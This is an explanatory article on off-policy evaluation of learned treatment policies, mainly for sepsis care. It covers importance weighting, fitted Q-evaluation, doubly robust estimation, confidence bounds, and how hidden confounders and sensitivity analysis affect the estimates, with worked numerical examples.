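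Published clinical evaluations often report very small effective sample sizes. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated policies on 500 patients, including one that chose treatments at random. For that policy, one patient carried almost 99% of the total weight. The paper also cites Lee and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of a learned policy on 2,531 intensive-care admissions. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learned sepsis policies. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

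| Evaluation | Records available | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned sepsis policy | 3,855 patients | 25 (count of non-zero weights) |
| Lee and colleagues (2024), intensive care | 2,531 admissions | 3.33 |
| Perera and colleagues, seven learned sepsis policies | 37,915 treatment decisions | 80 to 1,266 decisions |
| *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, random policy | 500 patients | 1.0 |
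| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, stroke | 44,894 patients | 93.6 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Perera and colleagues count decisions in stretches where doctor and policy overlap, and several of these may come from one patient. But the loss is large on every measure. In their comparison, an earlier method called neural fitted Q scored 12.80, against 9.40 for the clinicians, but this apparent improvement rested on 80 of 37,915 decisions.

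No particular effective sample size makes an estimate safe. The stroke study cites 10% of the original sample as a common threshold, but its own effective sample size was 1/48 of that. Li found that effective sample size could rank different sets of logs by their risk of error, but it was weak at ranking candidate policies within one log, and a threshold chosen on one benchmark did not carry over to others. When the behaviour probabilities were poorly modelled, settings with larger effective samples tended to have larger errors. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute the weights.

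### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long product of ratios by learning a function Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward if an agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. This function has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the target policy's action there and γ is the discount factor. If the target policy is random, Q is averaged over its possible actions.

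The evaluator starts with a function that predicts zero everywhere. For each recorded decision, the evaluator adds the observed reward to the discounted prediction for the next state, assuming that the target policy chooses the next action. The evaluator then fits a regression to predict this sum from the recorded state and action. After the first round, the function predicts only the immediate reward, and each further round extends the prediction by one step. To estimate the policy's value, the evaluator averages the final predictions over the patients' starting states, using the target policy's first action for each.

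Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need any episode to match the target policy from beginning to end. If one patient received the target policy's dose in the morning and a different dose in the afternoon, the morning decision is still useful, because data from other patients show what follows from the state it led to. In the two-action example, the 19,275 stays contain about 250,000 decisions, and half of them match the target policy. The method also doesn't need the behaviour probabilities, which helps when the data come from many operators.

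In return, the evaluator has to trust the regression. It must be able to represent the true Q function and the intermediate functions from each round, and the state must contain enough information to predict future reward. Each round uses the previous round's predictions as data, so errors don't average out as they would in a simple prediction task.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to robot policies that act on camera images. On four sets of simulated tasks, its estimates differed from the true discounted value by 2.3% to 5.6% on average. The paper also evaluated three policies for stacking blocks with a real arm, using 250 recorded attempts, none of which these policies had produced. The policies' true success rates, measured over 100 runs per task, were 33%, 58.5% and 81%, and the estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true value. Importance sampling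 would have been hard to use here because robot data rarely include action probabilities.

### Coverage

These results depend on coverage, or how far the data include the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. Theorists often measure coverage by dividing how often the target policy would reach each state and action by how often that pair appears in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a policy would give a certain dose to a certain kind of patient in 10% of its decisions, but that combination makes up 0.1% of the records, the ratio is at least 100. Steier (2025) explains in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that the data needed to learn a good policy from logs grow with this ratio. If the data lack something the policy would do, the ratio is infinite, and no amount of data suffices without further assumptions.

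When the logged data doesn't cover a policy's actions, importance sampling has no matching episodes to weight, but fitted Q-evaluation still produces an estimate. Deng and colleagues showed this by adding a policy that moved the robot at random to a set of trained ones. The random policy never completed a task, so its true value was zero. The data contained no actions like its own, and fitted Q-evaluation estimated its value at roughly 0.18 to 0.25 on one set of tasks, about the same as a trained policy whose true value was 0.20. Including the random policy lowered the correlation between estimated and true values on those tasks from 0.93 to 0.54. On two other sets, its estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.55.

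Data with too few failures cause a related problem, because the function has too few examples to learn what leads to failure. When Deng and colleagues trained the function on human demonstrations alone, almost all of them successful, the error was five to ten times larger than when they added attempts by half-trained policies. The data may also cover the later stages of an episode less well. In a test with chains of five tasks, the estimated success rate on the first task was 95%, close to the true rate of 96%. For completing all five, the estimate was 54% and the true rate was 76%, because few recordings contained the situations that arise after several successes in a row.

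Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Such patients nearly always receive aggressive treatment and often die, and the records included no comparable patients who were left untreated. The data therefore linked the usual treatment to poor outcomes but could not show that the alternative was worse.

Statistical intervals don't necessarily reveal poor coverage. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compares estimators on a public sample of the Open Bandit data, which records clicks on about 80 fashion items in an online shop. It uses logs from a policy that showed items at random to estimate the click rate of a second policy, whose measured rate was 0.00420. The direct method, the one-decision version of fitted Q-evaluation, gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474,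 which was the narrowest but excluded the measured rate. The intervals from importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were about 20 times wider and contained it.

This example is weaker evidence than it appears. The sample has about 10,000 impressions, and if the rate of 0.00420 comes from a sample of that size, it represents about 42 clicks and has a standard error of about 0.00065. The whole direct-method interval lies within one standard error of that rate. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence from a public dataset of forest types, where they could compute the exact value of any policy from the labels. The direct method gave an interval of 0.679 to 0.688, but the true value was 0.729. In a synthetic test, its error stayed at about 0.10 as the sample grew from 500 to 50,000. A regression with the wrong form can be off by nearly the same amount in every sample, so its interval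 stays narrow despite the error.

### Why better estimators cannot remove the problem

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that no method can always avoid both the exploding weights and the extrapolation. They assumed that the true value function of every policy is linear in known features and that the data covers every direction in feature space well. Even under these favorable assumptions, there are problems in which any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

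Fitted Q-evaluation gives an idea of why. If the target policy visits somewhat different states from those in the data, a small error in one round can grow in the next. An error that grows by half each round is about 195 times as large after 13 rounds and more than 3,300 times after 20. Good coverage of the features doesn't prevent this, because the features of the next state can magnify an error in a direction that the data cover well.

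The theorem describes the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Reliable estimates are possible when the target policy's states and actions stay close to those in the data, or when the regression meets a stronger condition called completeness. Completeness requires that if a round starts with a function the regression can represent, the regression can also represent the exact result of that round. Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. A hospital can at least examine how far a proposed policy departs from its doctors' decisions.

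### Combining weights with a model

Doubly robust estimation starts from a learned prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single decision, with recorded action a and reward r, each episode contributes

Q̂(s, π(s)) + w × [r − Q̂(s, a)]

The first term is the model's prediction for the target policy's action. The second is the importance weight times the difference between the recorded reward and the model's prediction of that reward.

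Suppose doctors give a drug to half their patients at random, the target policy gives it to everyone, and the model predicts that 60% of treated patients will survive when 70% do. The estimate starts from the predicted 60%. Half the patients received the drug, each with a weight of 2, and their survival exceeds the prediction by 10 points on average, so the correction is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 points. Adding it gives 70%, the true survival rate. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction does too. The estimate therefore approaches the truth in large samples if either the model or the behaviour probabilities are correct.

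For longer episodes, the evaluator applies the same correction at each step, working back from the end:

D_t = Q̂(s_t, π(s_t)) + ρ_t × [r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t)]

Here ρ_t is the probability ratio for decision t alone, and D is zero after the last decision. The estimate is the average of D₁ over all episodes. When the model is accurate, the ratios multiply only small errors, which greatly reduces the noise. But the ratios still multiply from step to step, so with a poor model and long episodes, the estimate can be as noisy as one from plain importance sampling.

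In Li's tests, replacing exact behaviour probabilities with estimates barely affected doubly robust estimation. Li considers the method a reasonable default when at least one of its two models is credible. Perera and colleagues doubt that this condition often holds in healthcare, where patient data are complex and sparse enough to make both models hard to estimate. If both models are wrong, the method's estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate.

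### The sepsis experiment of 2018

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether such methods could distinguish good sepsis policies from bad ones. They again used clusters of patients' measurements as states, this time 750. For each of 50 random splits of the patients into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), they learned a policy from the training set and estimated its value on the test set. They estimated the value with per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation, each with and without weighted normalisation, and with a simulation-like model of patients learned from the training data.

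The true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the two unweighted estimators gave results many orders of magnitude outside this range. The patient model's estimates varied little but were much too optimistic. They ranged from about 50, which would mean no patient died, to about 70, which would require no deaths and a large reduction in the average stay. The two weighted estimators gave believable numbers. However, Gottesman and colleagues warn that implausible results from the unweighted estimators are a reason to distrust the weighted ones too, since both kinds depend on the same few patients.

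The researchers then used the weighted estimators to compare four policies: the learned policy, the doctors' own, one that picked treatments at random and one that never treated anybody. The doctors' value of about 30 was easy to estimate because it required no reweighting. With weighted doubly robust estimation, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors', but all four medians were close and the estimates varied widely. Some of the patient model's upward bias had also carried over into these estimates. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and never treating anybody appeared to be the best policy. The only patients who matched that policy were those the doctors had never treated, and they were less ill to begin with.

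A simpler test, plotting mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, also failed. Some researchers, including Komorowski and colleagues, count it in the policy's favour if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for the random and no-treatment policies and got the same U-shaped curve. For vasopressors, the curves for all three policies were indistinguishable. Much of the shape arose because sicker patients receive larger doses. The researchers' division of doses into levels added to the effect, because most levels were close to zero compared with the largest doses.

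The experiment shows what was possible with one dataset and the methods of the time. Since then, more researchers have reported the effective sample size next to the estimate, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) does. Some also propose a different kind of policy. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* builds policies for sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis from the treatments that doctors most often choose for similar patients, so the records contain many matching decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation now offers an alternative that doesn't depend on complete matches. But *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still relies on weighted, per-decision and doubly robust estimates for intensive-care patients. The recent effective sample sizes in the table are also no more reassuring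 than those from 2018.

### Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

To find out which estimator is most accurate, researchers need problems in which they know the true value of each policy. DOPE, a benchmark that Fu and colleagues released in 2021, provides simulated control tasks with fixed datasets and a collection of target policies saved at various stages of training. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its measures, which cover both the accuracy of the estimated values and their usefulness for picking a policy. One of these, regret@k, is the difference in true value between the best policy in the collection and the best of the k policies with the highest estimates. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the tasks are hard because the target policies tend to visit states and take actions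 that differ from those in the data.

According to Deng and colleagues, methods that learn a value function, such as fitted Q-evaluation, were among the most accurate on DOPE's continuous control tasks. That ranking depends partly on whether the evaluator knows the behaviour probabilities, which are how likely the policy that produced the data was to choose each action. DOPE estimated them from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* used the true probabilities and obtained more accurate results from per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation. An online shop that logs its probabilities may therefore need a different estimator from a hospital that has to estimate them.

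A hospital can't check its choice of estimation method against the policy's true value, because that would require running the policy. Even within one method, the evaluator has many choices to make. When Deng and colleagues replaced the pretrained image-processing part of their model with one trained from scratch, the average error on the longest tasks rose from 5.6% to 32%. They could tell which version was better because they ran the policy in simulation. With logs alone, an evaluator would have had two different estimates and no direct way to choose between them.

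Evaluators sometimes check an estimate by comparing it with one from another method. The stroke study required its doubly robust and fitted Q estimates to agree within 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the original reward, well over the limit, and by 0.007 with a reward adjusted for confounding. The check is more useful for rejecting estimates than for confirming them. Both methods use the same records and a learned value function, so a gap in the data can bias both estimates in the same direction.

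A method can rank policies well and still misjudge how good they are. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, the estimates were off by 22% on average but had a correlation of 0.83 with the true values, which may be enough to choose which policy to test next.

### Picking the policy with the best estimate

Developers usually evaluate many candidate policies and report the one with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased, because the selected policy is likely to be one whose value was overestimated by chance. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

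Suppose ten policies are all as good as the doctors, with a value of 30 on the sepsis scale, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 45, or 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. At the same average length of stay, that difference would correspond to a fall in mortality from 21% to about 6%. With 100 such policies, the highest estimate would average 55, more than the value of a policy under which nobody died. Estimates based on the same patients usually have correlated errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

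The same bias arises when a learning algorithm picks the policy that does best on a set of records and the evaluator then reuses those records. Statisticians often guard against overfitting by cross-fitting, which means training a model on part of the data and applying it only to the rest. Li found that cross-fitting only the model that predicts outcomes made the bias slightly worse, because the policy had still been fitted to all the data. Learning the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight test settings. But this estimates how well the learning procedure does when trained on part of the data, whereas developers usually deploy a policy learned from all of it.

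A developer who also chooses among candidate policies needs a third set of records, kept aside until the choice is final. Of the 3,855 patients in Gottesman and colleagues' test set, only 25 had non-zero weights, so splitting the set in half would leave about a dozen of them for the choice and a dozen for the final estimate.

### Lower bounds with a stated confidence

Someone deciding whether to deploy may care less about the best estimate than about a value the policy is very likely to exceed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute such a lower bound from logs. The starting point is that each weighted return, wᵢGᵢ, is an independent quantity whose average over all possible episodes equals the policy's value. Standard inequalities limit how far a sample average can stray from this. If the returns lie between 0 and 1 and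 no weighted return can exceed b, Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V̂ − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

This holds for any distribution within those limits and any sample size, but b is the largest possible weight. In the two-action example with 13 decisions, b is 8,192. For 19,275 patients and 95% confidence, the margin is 8,192 × √(3/38,550), or about 72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about ten billion patients.

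Thomas and colleagues designed an inequality for data in which most weighted returns are small and a few are enormous. They cap the large ones at a threshold. Since no return is negative, capping can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Its margin depends on the threshold and the observed variation instead of the largest possible weight. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh later used such bounds to limit the chance of releasing a policy that performs below a chosen level.

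Capping doesn't add information missing from the logs. If two of the 19,275 patients match the target policy and the cap is 100, the capped average is at most 200/19,275, or about 0.01. The evaluator could conclude only that the survival rate is above some number smaller than 1%, even if the policy would save everyone. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that such methods can need too much data to be used in areas such as robotics, where data are scarce.

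The bootstrap gives tighter bounds but only an approximate guarantee. The evaluator resamples the recorded episodes with replacement many times, recalculates the estimate each time, and takes a low percentile of the results as the lower bound. This works reasonably well when many episodes contribute. But if only two patients match and both survived, weighted importance sampling gives a survival rate of 100% in every sample that includes either of them, and the 95% lower bound is also 100%.

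## State that the agent or the evaluator cannot see

Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both treat the recorded state as complete. It rarely is, and the consequences depend on whether the agent or the evaluator is missing information.

An agent that lacks information can't tell apart patients who need different treatment. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, and a drug raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases but lowers it from 90% to 80% in mild ones. A policy with access to severity treats only the severe cases, and 75% of all patients survive. Without that access, the best policy is to treat everyone, and 70% survive. The missing information lowers survival by five percentage points, but it doesn't distort the measurement. An evaluator who ran the treat-everyone policy would correctly measure 70% survival.

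The measurement itself goes wrong when the evaluator lacks information that the behaviour policy used. Doctors look at their patients and talk to them, but electronic records typically don't contain these observations in coded form (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*). If what the doctor noticed also affects the outcome, it is a confounder, and the evaluator can't separate the effect of a treatment from the reason for giving it. The link between actions and rewards in past data then no longer represents the effect of taking the action (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026).

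### How a helpful treatment can look harmful

Suppose a different treatment helps everybody, raising survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of patients with severe cases and 10% of those with mild ones. The table shows the outcomes for 2,000 patients, half of them with severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Survivors among treated | Untreated | Survivors among untreated |
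|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 77.5%, and treating no one would give 65%, so the treatment raises survival by 12.5 points. But if the records omit severity, the evaluator has only the bottom row, where treatment appears to lower survival by 21.5 points. The comparison is misleading because 90% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 10% of the untreated.

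None of the standard estimators corrects this. Doctors treated half the patients, so importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 2 and estimates 635 × 2 / 2,000 = 63.5% for treating everyone. Fitted Q-evaluation learns to predict 63.5% for a treated patient. Doubly robust estimation adjusts that prediction by its average error among treated patients, which is zero, so the estimate stays at 63.5%.

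If the records included severity, the weights would be 1/0.9 for treated severe patients and 1/0.1 for treated mild ones. The estimate would then be (540/0.9 + 95/0.1) / 2,000 = 77.5%, the true value.

### Why neither more data nor a test reveals the error

The 95% confidence interval for survival under treatment is about 60.5% to 66.5% with 2,000 patients and narrows to about 63.4% to 63.6% with two million. The true value, 77.5%, lies outside both.

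A statistical test can't detect the problem either. A second hospital could have equally ill patients, doctors who decide by tossing a coin, and a treatment that actually lowers survival from 85% to 63.5%. Its records would look the same as the first hospital's, with half the patients treated and the same two survival rates. Any test that uses only the records must therefore give the same result at both hospitals, even though treating everyone would save 77.5% of patients at one and 63.5% at the other. Adding variables to the records doesn't solve the problem, because they could always omit another one.

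Gottesman and colleagues warn that researchers cannot verify statistically that they have measured every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether anything important is missing. They note that this is a substantial task for a single treatment decision and harder for a sequence of decisions.

The records do put some limits on the answer. Half the patients received treatment, and 63.5% of them survived. With treatment, anywhere from none to all of the other half would have survived, so the survival rate from treating everyone lies between 31.8% and 81.8%. The same reasoning gives 42.5% to 92.5% for treating no one. These ranges require no assumption about the doctors, but they overlap too much to show which policy is better.

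### Summaries that lose recorded information

If the state summarizes a patient's history but omits a confounder that the hospital recorded, the effect is the same as if nobody had measured it. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of predicting how a patient will respond to a vasopressor. The summary might need to include the last dose, the total dose so far or every dose separately, depending on the clinical problem.

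In one experiment, the sepsis policy depended heavily on how the data were clustered. Changing only the random starting point of the clustering left 26% agreement with the original policy, give or take 5 points. Using 200 clusters instead of 100 reduced agreement to 14%, give or take 2 points.

This experiment measured how unstable the policies were, not how much confounding affected them. Some of the disagreements may concern doses that hardly affect survival. Still, a doctor who followed one of these policies would often be choosing a dose because of how the patients happened to be clustered. A finer summary doesn't necessarily help, because it leaves fewer patients in each cluster. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether the final state contains the information they would need to make the decision.

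### How much could a hidden variable change the answer?

Researchers who can't rule out a hidden confounder can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, works with the odds of treatment, which are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. It assumes that

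1/Γ ≤ (odds given the records and the hidden variable) / (odds given the records alone) ≤ Γ

Γ limits how much the hidden variable can change the odds of treatment. If Γ is 1, the variable has no influence on treatment, and if Γ is 2, it can at most double or halve the odds. The evaluator then finds the lowest and highest values of the policy consistent with the records and this limit.

In the severity example, the records contain 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients. To estimate survival if everyone received treatment, the evaluator uses each treated patient to represent one untreated patient on average. With Γ = 2, a treated patient may represent between half an untreated patient and two. In the worst case, each of the 635 treated survivors represents only half, so 317.5 of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment. Overall survival would be (635 + 317.5) / 2,000,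 or 47.6%. In the best case, each of the 365 treated patients who died represents half an untreated patient, and overall survival would be 72.6%.

| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 47.6% to 72.6% | 77.5% to 88.8% |
| 3 | 42.3% to 75.7% | 70.0% to 90.0% |
| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% |
| No limit | 31.8% to 81.8% | 42.5% to 92.5% |
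| True value | 77.5% | 65.0% |

With Γ = 2, the two ranges don't overlap, so the analysis appears to confirm the false conclusion that the treatment is harmful. The ranges start to overlap only at about Γ = 2.4. But the doctors' real behaviour corresponds to Γ = 9, because the odds of treatment are 9 for a severe patient and 1 in the records as a whole, so an evaluator who chose a limit of 2 would have set it too low.

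Choosing Γ is therefore the hardest part, and the data can't determine its value. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the doctors who make the decisions. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), researchers disagree about whether such a parameter needs a real-world interpretation. Masten and Poirier argue that it doesn't always need one, since what matters is that the assumption of no confounding may be false for some reason. Heckman argued that such analyses would have more influence if they rested on explicit economic models. For a deployment decision, somebody has to judge whether Γ = 5 is plausible, which is difficult if the number has no practical meaning.

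An experiment can sometimes provide a reference point for sensitivity bounds. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) examines a job-training study that randomised eligibility for the programme. This randomisation gives separate bounds on the programme's effect. The researchers ask how far they must relax the assumption of no confounding before the sensitivity bounds become conservative compared with the bounds from randomisation.

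Values of Γ from different papers aren't always comparable. Namkoong and colleagues use a version that goes back to the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, which compares the odds for two patients with the same records. In the severity example, the odds are 9 for a severe patient and 1/9 for a mild one, so this version gives a Γ of 81 instead of 9. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) treats both versions as special cases of one framework, but a reader still needs to check which one a result uses.

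### When only one decision is confounded

Namkoong and colleagues studied problems in which hidden information affects only one decision and the evaluator knows which one. Their main example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also worsen the patient's prospects. The researchers assume that after the decision about antibiotics, staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

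They tested their method in a sepsis simulator, where they could compute each policy's true value. A simulated stay had up to five decisions, with a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. One policy gave antibiotics at the start and another didn't, and both acted optimally afterwards. The researchers set up the simulation so that a hidden variable increased both the patient's chances and the probability of antibiotics. At Γ = 5, the simulated doctors gave antibiotics to 69% of the patients with better hidden prospects and 31% of the others.

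To calculate a lower bound on a policy's value, the method estimates the worst outcomes that Γ allows for patients who received a different first treatment. It uses a regression that penalises predictions above the observed outcome Γ times as heavily as predictions below it. A simpler method divides every positive weighted return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This bound is also valid but needlessly cautious, because the method doesn't require the adjusted weights to add up to the whole population.

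With data generated at Γ = 5, the regression method showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simpler method showed this only up to 1.75. A better calculation can therefore give a useful result where a simpler one gives none, even with the same data and assumptions.

In the sepsis test, standard estimates that ignored confounding at Γ = 2 exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics but still ranked the policies correctly. In the researchers' second simulation, about helping children with autism who speak very little, the standard estimate got the ranking wrong in one case. One policy started with language sessions led by a therapist and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The other used the device throughout. In the simulated records, clinicians gave the scarce devices to children they thought would benefit,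 partly for unrecorded reasons.

In the simulation where the policy that added the device later was worse, the standard estimate still favoured it. With Γ = 2, the bounds showed that confounding could explain its entire apparent advantage. When the researchers changed the simulation so that this policy was better, the bounds confirmed its advantage for values of Γ up to 4.2.

The assumption that only one decision is confounded is suitable when a strict protocol follows an initial choice. It is much harder to defend for the dosing problem that Gottesman and colleagues studied, in which doctors can use what they see at the bedside for each decision, every four hours. Namkoong and colleagues note that even two to five confounded decisions would require new methods.

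### When every decision is confounded

Suppose half the patients will survive and half will die, whatever the doctors do. The doctors have a slight sense of which patients are which. At each decision, they treat 59% of the future survivors and 41% of the others, which corresponds to Γ = 2 in Rosenbaum's version. Of the patients treated at every decision, 59% survive if there is one decision, 85% if there are five, and 99% if there are 13. Of those never treated in 13 decisions, only 1% survive. In the records, constant treatment would appear to save almost everyone, though it has no effect.

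This calculation follows an example by Namkoong and colleagues, who show that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even with unlimited data. At each decision, the odds of treatment are twice as high for patients who will survive as for those who won't, and these ratios multiply across decisions.

Sensitivity bounds must allow for this, so they widen in the same way. If a hidden variable could change each decision's probability ratio by a factor of 1.2, it could change the weight of an episode with 13 decisions by a factor of almost 11. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such bounds become uninformative for any realistic Γ after more than a handful of decisions. The bounds are wide partly because they allow the hidden variable to have the worst possible effect at every step.

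*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) avoids this growth by restricting how the hidden variable behaves. The variable may be a fixed trait, such as a patient's socio-economic status, or take a new random value at each step, but past actions must not influence it. The paper also evaluates a policy by its long-run average reward per step instead of its total reward per episode.

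Kallus and Zhou's method replaces the long product of probability ratios with one ratio per recorded state, which compares how often the target and behaviour policies would visit that state in the long run. The records would determine these ratios if the evaluator knew how the hidden variable had affected the doctors' choices. Because the evaluator doesn't, the method searches over every effect that Γ allows, keeps those consistent with the records, and reports the lowest and highest average reward. They prove that every value between these limits is compatible with the data and the assumptions, so no other method could narrow the range without further assumptions or information.

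In one test, an agent moved between two states with rewards of 1 and 2. The behaviour policy seemed to choose its actions at random, but it chose one of them with a probability of 25% or 75%, depending on a hidden variable. The true average reward was 1.5, and the bounds at Γ = 3 contained it under every set of movement probabilities that the researchers tried. However, the bounds are difficult to compute, and the researchers tested them only in very small environments.

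The restriction that past actions cannot influence the hidden variable also excludes many medical problems. In sepsis, for example, earlier doses change a patient's unrecorded severity. Kallus and Zhou say that without this restriction, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

### Recovering the value from imperfect measurements

Sometimes the records contain indirect signs of the hidden variable. Proximal methods use two such signs, called proxies, to work out what the evaluator would have found if the records had included the variable itself.

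Return to the severity example, and suppose every patient has two blood tests. Each is positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. The tests' errors are unrelated to each other, to the doctors' decisions and to the outcome. The evaluator divides the treated patients by the result of the first test:

| Treated patients | Second test positive | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 78.4% | 60.9% |
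| First test negative | 61.5% | 70.8% |

The group with fewer positive second tests contains fewer severe cases and has better survival. Survival rises by about 0.58 percentage points for each percentage point drop in the share of positive second tests. Among all 2,000 patients, the second test is positive in 50%. Extending this linear trend to 50% gives a survival rate of 77.5%, which is the true rate when everyone is treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 65%, which is also correct. The evaluator never learns which patients were severe in either case.

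The calculation depends on the tests' errors being independent. If the second test repeated the first test's result in one patient in ten, the estimate would drop to about 73%. The evaluator can't check independence directly because that requires knowing each patient's severity. The tests also need to be informative. If each were positive in 55% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones, the share of positive second tests would differ between the two groups by less than half a point, and chance variation would make the calculation unreliable.

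Bennett and Kallus (2021) extended this approach to sequences of decisions in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, their method learns two "bridge functions" of the proxies, one to replace the Q function and one to replace the importance weight, and combines them in a formula much like doubly robust estimation. The proxies can be the current observation and an earlier one, or two separate measurements of the same state, such as one from a cheap sensor that the policy will have in use and one from an expensive sensor available only during data collection.

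These choices limit which policies the evaluator can assess. If the previous observation is one of the proxies, for example, the target policy can't use it to make decisions. The method also works only if bridge functions exist. In a simple case with finitely many states, this requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and every hidden state must affect the observations in its own way. The evaluator has to argue for these conditions from knowledge of the system because the states are hidden.

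The method that uses current and earlier observations is difficult to apply in practice because it assumes that doctors respond to the patient's true condition and not to errors in the recorded readings. If a doctor raises the dose because a faulty monitor shows low blood pressure, the error has influenced the treatment and the current reading is no longer a valid proxy. Bennett and Kallus tested their method on a synthetic problem and in a sepsis simulator, where they control such details. More recent work, such as *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), improves how the bridge functions are learned but still assumes that they exist and that the observations contain enough information to identify them.

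### Hidden state that does not influence the behaviour policy

If the behaviour policy chose its actions from the recorded observations alone, a hidden variable isn't a confounder, but it can still mislead an evaluator who treats those observations as the full state. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) shows this with two states that look identical. The agent's previous action determines which state it reaches, and choosing "up" earns 10 in one and −10 in the other.

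If the behaviour policy reaches the rewarding state 90% of the time, a model fitted to its logs will predict an average reward of 8 for choosing "up". A target policy that always reaches the other state would earn −10. More data won't correct the prediction, because the average depends on which policy collected the data.

Importance sampling still gives an unbiased estimate here if the evaluator knows the behaviour probabilities, but it again requires a long product of ratios. Chaudhari and colleagues instead use these ratios to reweight the data when fitting the model, so that it describes what the target policy would encounter. Their estimates approach the true value as the dataset grows. In practice, they often had to cap the weights to reduce noise, which introduces some bias.

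Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs*, avoid the long product by using later observations to stand in for the hidden state. They look for a function g of the current and next few observations, F, whose average in each hidden state equals the target policy's value from that state. They can't check this property directly, so they look for a function that satisfies

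E[ρ × (r + γ g(F′)) − g(F) | H] = 0

Here ρ is the probability ratio for one decision, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, F′ is the same set of observations one step later, and H is the recent history before the decision. The equation means that, for any recent history, the predicted value should on average equal the next reward plus the discounted prediction one step later, adjusted for the target policy's choice of action. The history and the later observations have the same roles as the first and second blood tests in the severity example.

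The method works if a suitable function exists, if the recent history is informative enough about the hidden state, and if the data cover the states that the target policy would visit. Including more future observations makes it more plausible that such a function exists, but the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially.

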